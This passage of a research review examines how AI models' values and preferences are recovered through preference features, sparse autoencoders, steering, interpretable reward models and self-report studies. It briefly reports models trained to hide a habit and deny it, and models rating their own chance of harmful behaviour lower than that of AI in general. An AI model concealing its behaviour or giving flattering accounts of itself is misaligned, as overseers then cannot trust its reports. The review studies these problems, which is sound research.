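| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
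| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

To see how much the features left out, the researchers compared them with a reward model, a language model they had trained to predict the same choices without any readable features. They scored both by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the predictable part of people's choices.

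Some people in Community Alignment explained why they preferred a response. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active for that pair of responses. This supports the features, but 33.3% of explanations also matched one of four inactive features, so the matching was fairly generous.

The result for sustainability shows how a correct description can mislead. These people were probably judging relevance, because when the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability generally had nothing to do with what the user had asked. A dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since about 75% of the people described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

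The LMArena result has some experimental support. The refusal feature identified pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied, and people usually chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest scores and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the version trained without reversed labels, and its other abilities did not suffer. The examples identified by the feature therefore affect what a model learns.

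Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including the dislike of refusals, which the older method missed.

### Turning weights into editable sentences

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses the problem of too many possible explanations more directly. Its example is a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes, and nobody would suggest that the student chose Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this background knowledge, so it treats every difference between the two schools as an equally plausible cause.

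The researchers borrow that common sense from a language model, Qwen3-32B, in five stages:

1. They sample pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. The language model gives reasons for choosing each option, without knowing what anyone chose.
3. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions with a description of each end, such as "public" versus "private" for moral dilemmas.
4. It compares options on each dimension, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into scores.
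5. The researchers find the direction in an embedding space that best predicts each set of scores.

A preference model then estimates weights for these few directions instead of thousands of embedding numbers. After each choice, it can also output a sentence describing the inferred preference, such as that the person loves emotional films or would prefer to skip them. The person can remove the sentence or pick a different strength for the preference. The final weights balance fitting the choices with staying close to these edits.

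In experiments with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the discovered dimensions predicted new choices significantly better than the same number of random directions did. People's edits could improve the predictions further. However, random directions are a weak baseline, and the dimensions captured only about 14–17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for chatbot responses. A dimension can matter for choices without accounting for much of the variation, but with only 6% captured, the language model's dimensions may omit many differences between chatbot responses.

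### Replacing the human raters with a model

These three methods need only pairs of options and a record of which one was chosen, so they can be applied to a model as well as to people. With a model, researchers can more easily collect thousands of choices, present every pair in both orders, and use options written to vary length and candour independently. The human datasets also pool the choices of many people with different tastes, whereas these choices would all come from one model.

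Other parts transfer less well. Movva and colleagues removed factual questions because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. If a model usually picks the true answer, their method could attribute this to a confident tone. The editing step in *From Weights to Words* also transfers less well, because a person who corrects "you love emotional films" has some knowledge of their own taste, while a model's corrections would be self-reports that need to be tested against held-out choices to see whether they help.

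The embeddings also come from a separate network, so even a perfect list of features describes differences in the text, not how the model represents them. Researchers have to look at the model's own activations to learn that.

### Moral foundations as directions

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory inside 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models were seven pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained to follow instructions.

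They started with about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and another 200 about breaches of ordinary social norms. To find a direction for care, they averaged a layer's activations over the care scenarios and subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios:

v = mean(activations for care) − mean(activations for the contrast)

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In every base model, posts about a foundation tended to score higher on its direction than comparison posts did, at the layer where the separation was greatest. Since the base models had no training as assistants, the directions must come from learning to predict text. But the separation was modest in some cases. The researchers report AUCs above 0.55, and an AUC of 0.55 means that a post about a foundation would outscore a comparison post only 55% of the time.

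Instruction training changed these directions differently across model families. It increased the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers also *steered* the models by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations at one layer while the model answered. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, answers to a moral foundations questionnaire shifted the expected way, roughly in proportion to the multiple. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.41 points per unit before instruction training and 1.42 afterwards. A multiple of 0.2, about the most these models could take without losing general ability, would raise the instruction-trained version's rating by about 0.28 points. The same multiple would raise the rating by about half a point for the instruction-trained Mistral model, which has the largest slope the researchers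 highlight (2.62).

For some of the models, Yu and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders to break the directions into smaller parts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the care direction split into features including ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. The features closest to the foundation directions were concentrated around layers 15 to 19 in the Llama models, but near the first and last layers in Qwen2.5 7B. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten closest features moved questionnaire answers more than steering with the original direction did.

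I think Yu and colleagues go too far in taking the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several distinct dimensions and does not reduce to harm. A network that can distinguish stories about disloyal teammates from stories about disrespectful pupils will have separate directions for them, whatever role loyalty and authority play in its judgments. The steering results are stronger evidence, but they show changes in questionnaire ratings, which often predict a model's choices poorly.

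### Intrinsic and prompted values

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, which found a version of Schwartz's circle in models' activations, examines whether a model uses the same mechanisms when it expresses a value unprompted and when it follows an instruction to hold that value. The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers took 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. The models answered them with no special instructions and again with instructions such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave an "intrinsic" direction for that value when the models had no special instructions and a "prompted" direction when they did.

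The two directions overlapped. To test what was different about each, the researchers removed the part that pointed along the other and steered with what was left. The table shows the average change in the target value for Qwen2.5 7B across ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Questionnaire (six-point scale) | Free text (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
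| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

These effects are much larger than those for moral foundations, but the two studies measured the strength of the push differently. This study also used the questionnaire itself to choose the strength and the layer, which was in the middle of the network. It used the strongest push that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than 5 points.

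In the last two rows, the part unique to the prompted direction has a large effect on the questionnaire, but on free text it has little more effect than the part unique to the intrinsic direction. One explanation is that it partly represents obedience. Subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values gives similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476, even though the values conflict. Steering a model along the average of these directions also made it follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations more reliably, a task unrelated to values.

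This matters for any method that gives models personas to create variety. For example, some of the variation behind Ye and colleagues' five factors may reflect how strongly each model follows instructions about what to value.

Both studies of activations start with a list of concerns from a human theory, and even the sparse features in Yu and colleagues' study were the ones closest to a moral foundation. Researchers could use these methods to discover how a model represents care, but not to find a concern that neither theory includes.

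### Reward models with features learned without labels

Reward models offer a way around this. A reward model gives each response a score, which developers use to train a chatbot. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features:

r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model reading general web text. They then froze the encoder, discarded the model's later layers, and trained the earlier layers and the feature weights on about 80,000 pairs of responses, each marked with the better response. No one labelled the preferences with attributes such as honesty or safety. One of the resulting features, for calculations and programming, has a positive weight, and another, for harmful advice, has a negative weight.

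Readability did not reduce accuracy. The 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, ahead of much larger models of the time, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3. Replacing the trained encoder with a random starting point lowered the score to 68.4, so the features themselves helped.

The researchers also multiplied the weight of one safety feature and found that scores rose for safe responses to safety questions and barely changed elsewhere. This follows partly from how the score is calculated, because changing wᵢ can only affect the scores of responses for which zᵢ is not zero. But the result also shows that the feature was active mainly where its description suggested.

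Other feature-based reward models give similar lists of features. *SparseRM* (2025) picks out features of Gemma 2 9B that separate preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Four of the top ten features concern whether a statement is correct.

An autoencoder learns its features before it sees any preferences, so the features may not be relevant to preferences. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* and instead train the parts of a reward model together with its score. Their model has several scorers and a router that weights them for each prompt. By default, the scorers ended up nearly interchangeable. Of the 50 prompts routed most strongly to each scorer, an average of only 60.8% belonged to that scorer's main category. Adding penalties that made the router more selective and the scorers less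 alike raised this average to 84.8%, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

The categories in that test were academic, professional, cooking and fiction, which are subjects rather than values. Learning without labels removes the need for a researcher's list, but the dimensions it finds may not be evaluative.

It can also reveal unflattering ones. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that changes how Gemma 2 models write solely by turning sparse features up or down. They trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by AI models, to make the higher-rated response in each pair more likely. An automated process then sorted features into those about style, such as lists and punctuation, and those about ideas, such as honesty and safety.

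In the model with 2 billion parameters, disabling the add-on's changes to 11,143 honesty and safety features raised the error from 2.58 to 2.63. Disabling its changes to 15,391 style features raised the error to 5.12. Per feature, the style changes mattered about 37 times as much. In a model with 9 billion parameters, they mattered about 6 times as much. The exact ratios depend on an imperfect process for sorting the features, and the add-on does not faithfully reproduce normal training, since it badly damaged the larger model's arithmetic. But the result resembles Chen's finding about how much length and formatting matter to human raters.

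All of these reward models learn from existing preference datasets, which contain judgments by people, AI models or both. To study a particular model's own evaluative dimensions, a researcher could record an open model's activations for two responses as it compares them, train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two sets of activations, and estimate which features predict the model's choices. None of the studies above does all of this, although each step appears in at least one of them.

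### Names that another model writes

A feature is initially a direction and a number, and a language model usually names it. In SARM's examples, the names can fit the passages loosely. GPT-4o described one feature as ethical considerations, but the three passages that Zhang, Shi and colleagues print for it include a stock closing line inviting further questions. The passages for a "derogatory and offensive" feature include a mild joke about a bartender and advice to live frugally under an alias.

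Movva and colleagues test the name they give each feature by having a second language model use it to pick which response in each of 300 pairs has more of the feature. They keep the name if these picks correlate significantly with the feature's actual scores. This catches names that are completely wrong. But with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and such a name accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature. The researchers treat names as a starting point and recommend reading examples across the whole range of scores.

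Yu and colleagues take a similar view. GPT-5.1 wrote their descriptions and people checked them, but their main evidence that a feature is morally relevant comes from steering.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. For one layer of Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both versions. If the features were the network's real building blocks, both autoencoders should have found the same ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations and not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

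Newer work is more encouraging. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of many sizes on two large embedding models. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 features also appeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Their theory predicts that the features most common in the data are found first and persist as the dictionary grows.

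The two results are compatible if the common features are stable and the rare ones are not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Features that reappeared across training runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

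However, the unstable features together often covered the same small space in every run, so they were not just noise. Each run divided that space along different axes, which is the rotation problem of factor analysis again, confined to part of the dictionary. A researcher can train several dictionaries and trust a feature more if it recurs, but the feature for an important value that rarely comes up, such as respect for a patient's refusal of treatment, may not recur.

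### Readable features that don't affect the choice

A model might have a clear feature for encouragement, active on every warm draft, and still choose between drafts by length. Even a feature that seems to add to a score may have little effect on it.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, using about 695 pairs of responses per model. Such a model's score is an exact sum of contributions from its layers, so the parts that appear to matter most are easy to list. Nadaf compared this list with an experiment that replaced a part's activations on one response with its activations on the other and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between the two methods was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

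A likely reason is that later layers can compensate for a change in an earlier one, and the sum of contributions does not include this effect. The parts in this experiment were whole blocks of the network, not named features. SARM avoids the problem at its final step because nothing comes between its features and the score, but in an ordinary language model, many layers can lie between a readable feature and the choice.

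Steering has a different weakness. Researchers push a model's activations along a direction and its answers change, but the activations may rarely move far along that direction on their own. A strong push towards tradition can raise a questionnaire score by more than a point, even if a difference in how traditional two replies are would never have changed which one the model picked.

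## Asking the model to describe its own values

A researcher who wants to know what matters to a model can ask it. This takes little effort, requires no access to the model's internals, and gives an answer in ordinary language. But researchers can ask in different ways, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

### Values, reasons and weights

A researcher can ask a model to name its values. This leaves the vocabulary to the model, as a construct interview does, so the answer could include a dimension that no researcher has thought of. However, the answer isn't tied to any particular choice.

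A researcher can also ask the model to explain a specific choice. If its explanation for choosing one reply to the café owner is that the reply questions the forecast, the researcher can delete the sentence about the forecast from the reply and see whether the choice changes.

The researcher can also list some attributes and ask the model how much each one counted, for example on a scale from −100 to 100. The answers are easy to compare with weights estimated from the model's choices, but they can't reveal a dimension the researcher didn't list.

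A model could answer all of these questions from a learned description of itself. Suppose training has taught it to present itself as honest first and kind second. It will name honesty as its main value, say it chose the blunter reply for being more honest, and give honesty a weight of 90, kindness 60 and length 0. These answers agree with each other and would probably stay the same if the researcher asked again, even if the model actually picked whichever reply was longer.

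Training can affect a model's self-description and behaviour separately. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 56 models, each trained to have a hidden habit and not to admit it. With a small trained add-on, 50 of them described their habit correctly at least once.

### 300 statements about chatbot habits

Early studies of self-report mostly gave models personality questionnaires designed for humans. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported traits were stable but did not consistently predict what the models did in other tasks. The self-reports may be uninformative, or a trait like neuroticism may not describe any real difference between chatbots.

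Contreras designed the 300-item questionnaire to separate these explanations. It has 240 statements that a model rates from 1 to 5, such as one about giving more background than the user asked for, and 60 short scenarios with four possible responses each. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. The factor analysis used only the statements and kept 100 of them, grouped into five factors.

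To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor, and collected five answers to each from every model, for a total of 2,500. The 151 people rated 300 of these answers on the five factors. Three language models each rated every answer except those from their own company's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high scorer claims to do | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
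|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests, acts cautiously | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident, opinionated answers | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
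| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges mostly agreed about how the models behaved, so accurate self-reports could have correlated with their ratings. Noise limits how high that correlation can be. If r_s is the reliability of the self-reports and r_h that of the human ratings, the highest correlation we should expect is √(r_s · r_h). For guardedness this is √(0.975 × 0.62) = 0.78, but the observed correlation is −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

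Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the highest we should expect, but with only 25 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a model's answers (0.12). It correlated more with how often the model offered to do more (0.35), so models may have some idea of how much they add without being asked.

Self-reported responsiveness matched the model judges' ratings (0.53) more closely than people's (0.18). Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the link with the judges. Models may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like and use it both to describe themselves and to rate others. The evidence for this is thin, since the difference is only just significant (p = 0.04) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. Still, a researcher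 who had used only model judges would have concluded that self-reported responsiveness was fairly accurate.

The study shows that a borrowed vocabulary can't fully explain the gap. The statements describe chatbot behavior, and observers could see differences between models on at least four of the five factors. None of the factors correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for multiple tests.

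But the vocabulary isn't entirely the models' own either, because Contreras started with dimensions in the research literature. The five factors also summarise how models describe themselves. A factor analysis of the 2,500 answers might have produced different dimensions, and self-reports might have matched those better or worse.

The choice of prompts could matter too. On the four prompts meant to bring out guardedness, the correlation between guardedness and self-report was 0.35 instead of −0.14. On the four meant to bring out responsiveness, the correlation for responsiveness was −0.42 instead of 0.18. These figures are based on only about six to nine ratings per model, so they are too noisy to support a conclusion.

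### Declared and enacted values

The January 2026 study *Knowing But Not Doing* used human categories but tested them on realistic decisions. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, had two language models write actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten values, and arranged the actions into 15,000 questions with four actions each. Ten models answered the questions, and 47 people answered about 110 each. A respondent's *enacted* score for a value was how often they chose actions that expressed it. The *declared* scores came from a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

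The correlations between declared and enacted values (0.32 for models and 0.41 for people) each compare two lists of only ten numbers. For a single pair of lists, the 95% interval around 0.32 would run from about −0.39 to 0.79, so the gap between the two correlations is weak evidence that models and people differ. Using ten models barely narrows this interval because the models made almost the same choices. The correlation between any two models' enacted values was at least 0.99, while between two people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

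This uniformity limits what the study can show about self-knowledge, since one description of enacted values would fit all ten models equally well. It may also mean that the actions differed in quality as well as in the value they expressed. If someone asks how to deal with debt, saving money is better advice than impressing colleagues, whatever the adviser's values. The average enacted values of people and models correlated at 0.99, which fits this explanation.

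The models did understand the values. When researchers named a value and asked for the action that best expressed it, four of the models picked the right one 88.7% of the time on average. Their questionnaire answers were also less stable than their decisions. Rewording the prompts changed questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average, relative to their mean, and enacted scores by 2.5%.

A mismatch between the questionnaire and the scenarios can't explain every gap between a model's self-reports and its behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* built its scenarios from the questionnaire's statements, and self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly.

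### Is the answer about this model?

A model's self-report can be accurate without containing any knowledge specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this by asking 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then checked whether the model could predict which subjects it would do this in most often.

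The model's predictions from a description of the situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour. Showing it the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But when the researchers asked the same model about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour about equally well (0.28). The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation with its behaviour (0.35).

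The one clear effect of mentioning the model itself was to make its estimates more favorable. Given only a description, models estimated that they would do something harmful 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. There was no sign that larger models estimated their own behavior more accurately. A model's claim that it rarely gives in to pressure may reflect what it has learned about AI assistants, adjusted in its own favor.

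Most studies of self-report omit this control, which matters most when a report is accurate. A model's report that it values honesty, for example, may be accurate only because nearly all assistants value honesty.

### Explanations of single choices

Freedman and Toni tested the other two kinds of question. In their experiment on drugs, policies and software, a model also had to name the attribute that mattered most to each choice. In a separate conversation, the same model scored each of the four attributes from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was. They compared both answers with the attribute that contributed most to the choice according to their fitted choice model. The named attribute matched in 61.0% of cases and the highest-scoring one in 61.3%.

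These figures are less impressive than they seem. An attribute can explain a choice only if the chosen option is better on it, and often only one or two attributes met that condition. If the researchers drew the attribute levels evenly, someone who saw only the choice and named one of these attributes at random would have matched the fitted model about half the time.

The models' explanations matched the fitted results more often when one attribute clearly dominated. The named attribute differed from the fitted one 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in importance, and 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

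Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 cases in which the fitted attribute differed from the one the model had named. Removing the information about the fitted attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of these cases, while removing the information about the named attribute changed it in 36%. The model's past choices were therefore a better guide to what would change its decision than its own explanation was.

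### Preferences instilled by fine-tuning

The strongest evidence for accurate self-report comes from an experiment in which researchers created the preferences themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in five steps:

1. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. Each decision involved five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100.
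2. They *fine-tuned* the models, meaning that they trained them further, on 50 choices per character. In each pair, the character chose the option with the higher weighted sum of attributes. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights behind these choices with a logistic model.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they weighted each attribute.
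5. They compared the reported weights with the estimated ones.

Because the weights are random, a model can't use common sense to infer that its version of Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. It also can't look back at its choices, because they are in other conversations. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' answers to the same questions were almost uncorrelated with the fine-tuned models' weights (0.10 and −0.01).

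The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Accuracy rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. The highest published correlation for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

Correlations of this size don't necessarily mean that a model knows how strongly each attribute counts. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, reports that give only the direction of each preference, with no information about its strength, can reach a correlation of

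r = E|w| / SD(w) = 50 / 57.7 = 0.87

where w is the true weight. A model that got the direction right 81% of the time and knew nothing else would score 0.54. To reach 0.74, it would have to be right about 93% of the time. Comparing the sizes of the weights separately from their signs would show how much more the models know.

The training on correct reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled. Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result comes closest to testing a model's existing preferences, but the weights were not random, so a model might use common sense both to choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean and to report what Valjean would care about. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, suggest this explanation for a similar result in open models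 that were not fine-tuned on preferences. Asking a different model to report the weights, as Blandfort and Pawar did, would show how much of the accuracy is specific to the model that made the choices.

The model also made all of these choices in character. The experiment shows that a model can report what guides its choices when it plays Macbeth, but that ability may not extend to the values behind its own advice.

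Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examine their own decisions. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe a preference at the same time as it taught them to act on it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own processing, as well as to use information that isn't in the prompt. An accurate report could instead come from stored knowledge, just as a person can know that they are careful with money without watching themselves decide what to buy. Stored knowledge would be enough for finding out which attributes a model uses, provided that it stayed accurate when the model's behaviour changed.

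### Looking inside accurate reporters

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models to find out what makes a report accurate. Models of every size they tried, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately.

A more carefully tuned version of that model made good choices long before it reported accurately. The researchers did not train it on reports.

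| Training step | Correlation of choices with the instilled weights | Correlation of reports with the weights behind the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A language model can apply a set of weights consistently and still describe them badly, as the model at step 1,000 did. The way researchers ask also matters. In a single run with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training.

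To find where each model stored its preferences, the researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning from one group of layers after another. In the model that reported its preferences accurately, they depended on layers five or six places earlier (out of 64) than in the inaccurate one. The researchers then took a smaller model that had failed to report accurately and fine-tuned only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. Its reports became much more accurate. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the later layers to put it into words.

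They also tested whether accurate reporters use the same parts of the network to choose and to report. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each pair on one new character, with one add-on attached to the model from step 1,000 and the other to the model from step 3,000. For each add-on, they estimated how much each part of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

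This is evidence that some accurate reports draw on the same stored preference as the choices do. But the scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether an individual report is trustworthy. In this comparison, every accurate reporter was built on the later version of the model, so longer training could explain some of the difference. The preferences were also simple weighted sums, and a model may not choose between two pieces of advice that way.

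### Broad traits and specific weights

Contreras's results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues because Contreras tested whether self-reports rank 25 models correctly, while Plunkett and colleagues tested whether one model's reports rank its own weights correctly.

Suppose model A gives candour a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1, while model B gives them 4 and 3. Asked to rate the importance of each from 1 to 5, A answers 5 and 3, and B answers 4 and 2. Both models' ratings correctly rank candour above warmth. But comparing the ratings across models would wrongly suggest that A gives more weight to both qualities than B does. To make this comparison accurate, each model would need to have information about how other models behave and use the rating scale in the same way they do.

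The question has to be specific even when answers are compared within one model. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison and found a correlation of only 0.04 when they gave models just a description of the situation.

The best test of this is *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 models broad and specific questions before the same tasks. The broad questions covered the Big Five traits. The specific ones were about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the specific answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on tasks involving risk, honesty and sycophancy. The best Big Five trait for each task reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

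Part of the 0.40 arises because the questions influence the behaviour. When a questionnaire asked about a policy such as avoiding losses, models tended to adopt it. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link largely disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty. It also remained for a fourth task, on implicit bias, but there the relation within a single conversation had been negative, with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias accompanying more stereotyped answers.

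| Study | What the model reported | What the correlation compares | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | General habits | Different models | 0.09 |
| *Knowing But Not Doing* | Importance of ten values | Ten values | 0.32 |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it would do something | Situations, for one model | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Intentions for a specific task | Repeated runs of one model | 0.40 on three tasks, in one conversation |
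| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights of five listed attributes | Attributes, for one model | 0.40 to 0.54, or 0.70 to 0.75 after training on correct reports |

Models can sometimes report broad tendencies too. Plunkett and colleagues built on earlier work in which models fine-tuned on risky or cautious choices could report which tendency they had acquired. Such fine-tuning probably produces a much larger difference than those Contreras measured between ordinary chatbots.

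The most accurate reports so far come from questions that list the attributes in advance, but finding a new dimension requires an open question. A researcher could use open questions to collect candidate dimensions, then ask the model to weight them in a specific kind of choice. Asking a second model the same questions would show which answers are particular to the first.

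## How to test whether a recovered dimension is one the model uses

Interviews, factor analyses and self-reports produce candidate dimensions. Six tests can show whether a model uses a candidate dimension. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What passing means | What failing means |
|---|---|---|
| The dimension recurs with new samples, prompts and labeller models | It isn't an accident of one dataset | It may come from the prompt or the labeller |
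| Its structure is clearer than chance would produce | The measurements contain a real pattern | The pattern may be noise |
| It is distinct from length and style | It adds something to a simpler description | The simpler description may be enough |
| It predicts held-out choices | It goes along with something that affects choices | The model doesn't use it in these choices, or the researcher measured it badly |
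| The choice changes when only that dimension changes | The model uses it in this kind of choice | The model doesn't use it here, or the change was too small |
| The method recovers preferences that researchers planted by training | The method can find a dimension known to be there | The method misses real dimensions, or the training failed |

A dimension can recur, have a clear structure and be distinct from length without affecting any choice. Contreras's five factors, for example, recur reliably but barely track behaviour. The planting test applies to a method rather than a particular dimension. It comes last because it is the only test where researchers know the right answer.

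None of these tests requires access to a model's internals. Lin considers experiments on internals essential only for claims that a model's processes resemble human processes.

### Recurrence across prompts, models and labellers

Small changes in wording can reverse a result. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Translation can also shift answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* audited 37 models that answered surveys as if they were particular employees. Switching between Lithuanian and English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 for asking again in the same language.

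The set of models needs to vary as well. Contreras repeated the factor analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer's models each time, and between 90% and 100% of the items stayed on their original factors. But without OpenAI's four models, the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to .611, compared with .961 between two halves of the full data. That factor seems to depend heavily on how OpenAI's models differ from the rest, and splitting the data in half could not have shown this.

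Researchers should not expect labeller models to agree perfectly, because people don't either. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, pairs of people chose the main Schwartz value in each of 1,000 short texts and agreed on 62.4% of them. Random disagreement mostly averages out over many texts, but systematic disagreement does not. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that each labeller has its own pattern of errors, which biases the results if the errors are related to what the study compares. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures the effect of labelling errors by running the same analysis on correct labels and on a model's labels, then checking whether the conclusion changes.

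Labellers can be wrong even when they all agree. *Do LLMs Have Values?* had five models vote on which values each survey question bears on. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, though neither is an obvious fit.

### The same features in two versions of a case

If a model recognises what matters in a case, irrelevant additions should not change what it picks out. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, turned this idea into a test that needs neither human answers nor a model as judge. Their method, published in July, has four steps:

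1. GPT-5.4 wrote short moral cases, of which the researchers kept 1,000. The cases cover 50 combinations of moral foundations in four social settings.
2. The researchers made noisy versions by adding irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an unrelated chat history.
3. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each version three times, and the researchers merged the three lists.
4. An embedding model compared the lists. Each feature got a score for its closest match in the other list, and the researchers averaged these scores.

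The average similarity between clean and noisy versions was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. As a baseline, the researchers compared the lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases, which scored 0.57 to 0.69. A much weaker model with half a billion parameters scored near or below 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about.

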